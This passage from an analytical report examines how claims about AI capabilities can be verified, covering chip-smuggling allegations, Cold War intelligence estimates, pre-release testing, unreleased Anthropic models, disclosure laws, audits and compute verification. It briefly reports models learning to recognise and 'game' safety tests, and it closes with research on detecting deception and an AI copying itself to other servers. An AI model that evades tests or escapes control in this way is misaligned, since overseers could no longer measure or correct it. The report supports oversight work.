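The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips from the model. Finding the signs would support the claim, but failing to find them wouldn't disprove it, because DeepSeek might have removed them. Satellite images of Inner Mongolia wouldn't show whether the claim is true either.

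Later evidence is mixed. The story said the new model was expected as early as the following week, but V4 came out two months later. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's chips to train V4. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used the two kinds of chips for different stages of training. Other reports alleged that smugglers had dismantled thousands of Blackwell chips in third countries and taken them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "farfetched", according to TechCentral.ie. Public estimates of smuggling are large enough to make the official's claim plausible, but they can't show which developer received the chips.

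The government may have had a good reason to withhold its evidence. If the information came from one of the few engineers who knew about the chips, even a few details could expose that person. But an official with weak evidence would also refuse to explain it, and readers can't tell which is true. The administration was divided at the time over chip sales to China, which gave officials on either side a motive to talk to reporters.

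When R1 came out, White House AI adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. His claim was unsupported at the time but turned out to be partly right. DeepSeek later made a limited admission, and the American companies later made detailed accusations. The September 2026 advisory is easier to examine than the statements about chips because it is more specific. It names companies and methods, and it accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, CyberScoop reported.

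An analyst can use an anonymous claim about "large volumes" of chips to decide where to look next, but should not add those chips to an inventory as if the claim were a shipment record. Dozens of news articles repeating the same official's statement add no further evidence.

### Two Cold War estimates

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that the agency was worrying about Soviet progress in artificial intelligence as early as 1964. The CIA's estimates of Soviet weapons are a better test of secret intelligence, because later evidence showed how wrong they were.

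The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which Langan Riekhof and Lin describe as at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. However, the CIA memorandum they cite, from July 1948, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, which was about four years too late, and mid-1950 as the earliest possible date. Secret collection was much more successful after the test, when an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, even though the Soviet government was hiding the test.

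A decade later, the error went the other way. In 1958, the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears with public boasts, including a 1959 claim that one factory had produced 250 rockets in a year. Classified estimates were lower but also far too high. In June 1961, US intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 50 to 100. By September, after satellites had photographed much of the country, the estimate had fallen to 10 to 25, but the true number was about four.

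The open estimate was therefore too high by a factor of about 250, and the June secret estimate by a factor of 12 to 25. (Alsop counted missiles and the agencies counted launchers, so the factors aren't strictly comparable.) Both relied too much on what Soviet factories might be able to produce. The satellites improved the estimate because they let analysts look for the launch sites. Today, commercial satellites let outsiders look for large data centers, but they can't photograph a training run or an algorithm.

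### Whether to create an open-source agency

SCSP wants the United States to create a new institution for open-source intelligence, mainly because it considers finding and processing public information a specialist job. An analyst who writes about Chinese industry may not have time to monitor hundreds of websites or know how to check a dataset's origin. Chinese websites increasingly require real names, local phone numbers or official identification, so even "open" material can take professional skill to reach. A dedicated collector could also save documents such as the Chinese army's procurement requests before they disappear.

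An open-source intelligence institution could hire people without security clearances. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) says current rules keep many qualified people who have lived in China out of intelligence work, yet those people may be the best at reading Chinese technical documents. The institution could also buy commercial data once for the whole government and publish some of its work. From the 1940s until 2013, US intelligence published translations of foreign media, and academics used them to study closed societies. Restoring that service would let outsiders catch mistakes.

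SCSP also cites an estimate, which it traces as far back as 1969, that public and commercial sources can supply more than 80% of the information needed for intelligence and related work. This is a poor argument for the agency because the estimate is old and it's unclear how anyone would count units of information. The missing 20% could also include the most important fact, such as whether a country intends to attack.

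Under the proposal, the institution could be an independent agency, a 19th member of the intelligence community, or an office within ODNI that coordinates the other members' work. SCSP also describes an alternative with no new body, in which existing analysts would use more open material and follow common standards for it.

Open and secret evidence are often most useful together, and a separate open-source agency could make them harder to combine. The CIA's director already oversees open-source work, and ODNI is trying to coordinate purchases, so a new agency might duplicate their work. A central collection of commercial data would also put private information about Americans in one place. If every department relied on the same translations and datasets, one mistake could spread to all of them.

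SCSP replies that ordinary analysts can't replace dedicated collectors, however much open material they use. That seems right for obscure Chinese documents. It's less clear that a general open-source agency would have prevented the surprise over DeepSeek, because much of the evidence was in English and easy to find. The smaller technical team Fist proposed would have addressed that failure more directly. He suggested housing it at NIST, which can pay relatively well and hire more flexibly than most agencies.

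A trial could provide better evidence than either side has now. SCSP suggests that each agency set up a team that uses only open and commercial data, then compare its assessments with classified ones on the same subjects. For AI, both groups could forecast the next Chinese model's release date and test scores, and the release would show which group was closer. SCSP warns that earlier experiments, including a project called Open Source Works, ended without a measurable effect on the wider intelligence system.

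### Confidential testing agreements

Some of the best evidence about American models comes from government testing under agreements with developers, and is neither open nor classified. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's institute has made similar agreements. The developer usually keeps the weights and lets the testers use the model remotely, sometimes with its safeguards reduced or switched off. The testers run their own tasks and share their findings with the developer. They may publish a summary later, but trade secrets and dangerous details remain confidential.

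Voluntary access agreements with developers let a government test unreleased models directly, which it can't do through public testing. This costs far less than recruiting a spy, and the developer can explain unexpected results. But the developer can decide which version to provide and when, and the agreement may not cover models that the company uses only internally. A testing body that depends on voluntary access also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that grant it.

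Testers need to know that they have received the right model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a possible solution that uses a protected area of a chip, which runs only code both sides have approved. It could confirm that the tested weights are the same as those the company later deploys, without revealing the weights to the government. Existing chips may not be secure enough to resist a determined state, and a poor test would still be uninformative even if the method worked.

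Agreements with American developers let the US government test some models before release. Nobody has announced a similar agreement with a Chinese developer, so the government usually has to wait for a Chinese model's release or spy on its developer. Officials who measure China's lag from their own early tests of American models will find a longer lag than the public does, and they can't always explain how they arrived at it.

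Governments receive other confidential information from companies, such as OpenAI's 2024 briefing about its lead and a set of Nvidia documents that a House committee obtained. The committee's chairman said the documents showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Outsiders have only the chairman's account of the documents.

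Ellis has said that much of the information relevant to competition with China is in the private sector, according to MeriTalk. The Cipher Brief argues that US intelligence analysts should be able to consult American companies more freely. Analysts must now clear bureaucratic hurdles first because agencies treat such contacts as foreign intelligence collection. Looser rules would give analysts quicker access to technical experts, but could also let agencies gather information about Americans with less oversight.

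Sharing more information also creates more places to steal it from. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). A government tester's report on an unreleased model could be nearly as valuable to a foreign spy as the developer's own notes, especially if it lists the attacks that worked.

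## Where claims about AI systems are hard to verify

A government can test a model before release under a confidential agreement with its developer, but everyone else can test only released models, which are often not the developer's best. Public evidence about unreleased models comes mostly from statements by developers, who may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what they have built.

### Models that outsiders can't test

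A test of a released model gives a lower bound on what its developer can do. The bound is also out of date, because the model existed for weeks or months before outsiders could use it.

| Model | Earliest documented date inside the company | Public date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | August 2022, when OpenAI began recruiting outside testers | March 2023 (release) | about 7 months |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026, when employees could use an early version | April 7, 2026 (announcement) | 6 weeks |
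| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 2026, when training ended | no release planned | open-ended |

The GPT-4 dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI didn't state when its testers first got access, so the true gap may be shorter. For Mythos Preview, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) also gives a gap of at least six weeks.

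Anthropic described Model 2 in a risk report in August 2026. Its employees were using the model heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points on this test probably means little. The 12-point difference between Model 2 and Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss.

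Even direct access to a model doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of two further unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between August and October. METR understands that Anthropic uses other codenames internally, so outsiders will have trouble telling whether either model later became a product.

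Leaving out unreleased models can distort a trend as well as a ranking. Anthropic had reported that its models' scores were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR got a higher figure, 1.9 times, because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. But if 1.9 is right, four months of unseen work equals almost eight months of progress at the old pace.

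Estimates of China's lag have the same weakness and could be too low or too high, depending on which country's developers hold back more.

Even a released model can be hard to measure. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes an independent test in which Fable 5 scored 22%, behind GPT-5.5's 24%, because Anthropic's safeguards interfered. Testing with the safeguards off would measure a model that the public can't use, but a score with them on may soon be wrong because Anthropic can adjust them at any time. Contaminated benchmarks, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes their scores weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the American level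 within months.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

A company gains from looking strong when it wants investors, customers or recruits, but from looking weak, or at least unremarkable, when officials are deciding whether to restrict it.

One documented overstatement is Elon Musk's January 2026 claim of 1 GW for Colossus 2, almost three times what its visible cooling could support. The claim would impress investors, but nobody has shown that Musk made it for that reason.

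Satellite imagery can't verify claims about what a model does for its developer. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its *System Card* (2026) claimed that the model made technical staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what that meant. On a straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to lose them and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. Redwood Research evidently doubted this, because the post's title says that a true fourfold gain would "radically shorten" its author's timelines for AI progress. The claim may be an overstatement, but nobody has measured the real figure. It also appeared in a technical document, where a company wouldn't normally court investors.

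By October, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers and partly because individual productivity isn't the same as the company's speed. Suppose half the time on a research project goes to work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half to waiting for training runs. The project now takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54 of the original time, so it moves only about 1.8 times as fast. The employees could therefore be right about their own work even if the company's progress sped up by far less than 12 times.

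The best documented understatement also comes from Anthropic. METR read the public and private versions of the August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR didn't establish a motive. The understatement may be innocent, since the report covered events only up to July 15 and Anthropic leaves out details that could help competitors.

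A low public estimate could also have a less innocent explanation. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and a low estimate could delay the scrutiny that follows from crossing it. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, which gave it a reason to appear to be making rapid progress. Analysts usually give extra weight to statements that hurt the speaker, but that rule is little help when the same statement could please investors and alarm regulators. Analysts also can't correct for bias by discounting every company's claims by a fixed percentage, because they don't know the direction of the bias.

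### When repetition looks like confirmation

Analysts often check a doubtful claim by looking for a second source. The second source adds more if it could have shown that the first was wrong.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer has a secret model better than anything on the market. The odds are 1 to 4. A report then appears that would be three times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

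new odds = old odds × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability if it is false)

The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A second report of the same quality, based on separate evidence, triples the odds again to 9 to 4, or 69%. If the second report only repeats the first, it was equally likely to appear whether or not the claim is true, so its likelihood ratio is one and the probability stays at 43%.

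The error grows quickly with the number of copies. An analyst who treated five articles based on one source as independent would multiply the odds by 3 five times and get 243 to 4, or 98%. Some reports are partly independent. A reporter who interviews the original source again might catch an obvious lie but not a sincere mistake. If this second report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds after both reports are 4.5 to 4, or 53%.

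METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is an example of a claim that soon looked better confirmed than it was. METR started with Anthropic's scores for its own models, from which the company had calculated its figure of 1.7, added the newer models, and published its report on November 5. KSL and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) then carried largely the same news story, and Infobae and The Indian Express published their own. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his, and Mowshowitz called the result consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

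The half a dozen apparent confirmations here all depend on data from inside Anthropic. McCandlish's agreement adds little, since he works for the company that supplied the numbers. The news articles add no evidence about whether the numbers are right.

METR's own contribution is much stronger evidence than a repeated claim. METR had internal test scores, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews, so it could have found a calculation error or a biased choice of models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a large acceleration, which makes wishful analysis less likely. But Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests for data, and METR would have struggled to notice if the scores themselves were wrong. Running the unreleased models on tasks that Anthropic had never seen would be a more independent check. Such access is possible, because Anthropic, Google,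 Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

The claim also lost some of its qualifications as it spread. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. KSL's story opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", and mentions the restriction to well-specified tasks only later. The Indian Express reports employees' estimate of a 12-fold gain as an average, while Infobae reports it as an upper limit.

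A retelling can also add claims that the original source didn't make. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) gives safety concerns as the reason Anthropic won't release Model 2. Anthropic had told Axios only that it regularly trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Safety may have played a part, and Mowshowitz considers it one of several plausible reasons, including that Model 2 is too specialized to sell. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns that it isn't the organization's official view, so citing it as the OECD's position would lend an intergovernmental body's authority to an unconfirmed explanation.

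To avoid counting one observation several times, analysts should trace each report back to whoever made the original observation, and count observers instead of articles. This isn't always possible, since the original report may be anonymous or in a Chinese database that has closed to foreigners. An analyst who can't find the original should assume that similar reports share a source.

### What disclosure laws would let outsiders check

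Until recently, developers largely decided for themselves what to publish about their models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation it had promised governments. Fortune (2025) reported that Google called the documentation "forthcoming" on April 2 but still hadn't published it a week later. OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks after launching the product.

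California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, turn some of these promises into legal requirements. Both cover models that a company uses only internally, as does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, developers must plan for the risks of internal use and write reports on their safeguards and the remaining risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

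Outsiders can then examine a developer's argument, which can be useful even without the underlying data. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated AI research and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Readers can also compare successive reports to see whether a developer quietly drops a measurement.

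Outsiders can't check a developer's measurements or find out about a model that the developer decides it doesn't have to report. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that frontier AI rules differ widely in whether they cover internal use, and that some exempt research and development without defining where it ends. For example, Anthropic calls Model 2 an exploratory version from its normal research process, which sounds like exempt research, but employees were using it heavily for everyday coding. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, but another company might not.

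The rules also allow very brief answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more than 70 pages long, and its contents list shows that the section on internal deployment takes up less than one page. A page can be enough if it contains the right facts, such as when employees first used the model and how it scored that day.

Fines are unlikely to deter the largest developers. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to The Paypers, a payments industry news site. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. Bad publicity may be a greater deterrent, but only if somebody notices the violation.

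### What auditors would add

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The federal government has arranged faster but looser oversight. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. The companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their safeguards and will coordinate their work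 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

An auditor can check things that no outsider can, such as whether the model described in a safety report is the one employees use, but how much the public learns depends on the contract. The terms that CNA lists don't include publishing the auditors' findings, and an auditor can monitor safety without checking claims about capability or the speed of research. Each company also chooses and presumably pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. METR avoids part of this conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations, although it accepts free use of the companies' models.

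Even when a reviewer sees a lot of evidence, little of it may reach the public. In its work at Anthropic, METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal, and wrote that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. By contrast, METR said that in the earlier four-company exercise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the report.

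McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a road map" for going faster. This is a serious argument, since competitors would read the evidence as closely as any regulator, but it applies much less to test scores alone. A developer could publish the best score of any model it had in use three months earlier, on a fixed set of tests that an auditor had run. Outsiders could then calculate how far public models trail internal ones without learning how the developer made its progress.

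Congress could also subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Mowshowitz endorses the idea and thinks Congress should ask for METR's full report. Legislators could then read the missing evidence, though the public still might not see it.

### Open sources under an international agreement

A company that hires an auditor wants to appear cooperative, but two governments that agreed to limit AI development would each have to assume that the other might cheat.

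In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give inspectors two tasks: to check that owners of large computing clusters have described their declared uses accurately, and to check that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six methods that could each work independently. Three rely on hardware (security features inside the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use) and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies). They treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements.

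Limits on AI training can be hard to verify because a cluster too small for satellites to find reliably can still exceed them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, about 290 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 100 days, but satellite searches become unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100s. Even a permitted group of 16 could pass 10^22 operations in 18 days, although it would need about five years to reach 10^24.

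Chip counts from public records would be more useful, because inspectors could compare them with what each country declares. But a count with an error of 10% would reveal only gross cheating. Suppose a country declares 950,000 H100s and the estimate from public records is a million. The difference is within the margin of error, but 50,000 hidden chips could perform 10^24 operations in 14 hours.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose combining open sources with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one side demands to see a site it suspects. A satellite image of a building with unexplained cooling equipment would be a good reason to demand an inspection. Inspectors could then count the chips and ask who uses them, which an image can't show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues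 that such physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that isn't ready, though it requires governments to let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are computing. In one method, called compute accounting, the data center keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun samples of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the inspectors accept the recorded chip-hours and check whether the chips' remaining capacity would be enough for a forbidden run.

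Verifying a compute limit by rerunning recorded work requires nearly complete records. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 97% of them, the remaining 2.2 million are enough for 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the proposed limit. The trusted computers needed for the reruns don't exist yet, and many verification methods need years of further research.

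Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues caution that how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or practiced at lying those people are. Intelligence agencies could also start at once, but other countries would have trouble checking the agencies' reports. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist today.

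It is similarly hard to tell from open sources whether an AI system is already operating outside human control. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists, concludes that open-source methods can reveal anomalies but can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Anyone can search conversations that users post online for deceptive behavior, but many of the most informative records, such as a developer's internal logs, are private. The paper rates the chance of spotting an AI system that copies itself to other servers as low for an investigator using public data but high for one with a regulator's access.
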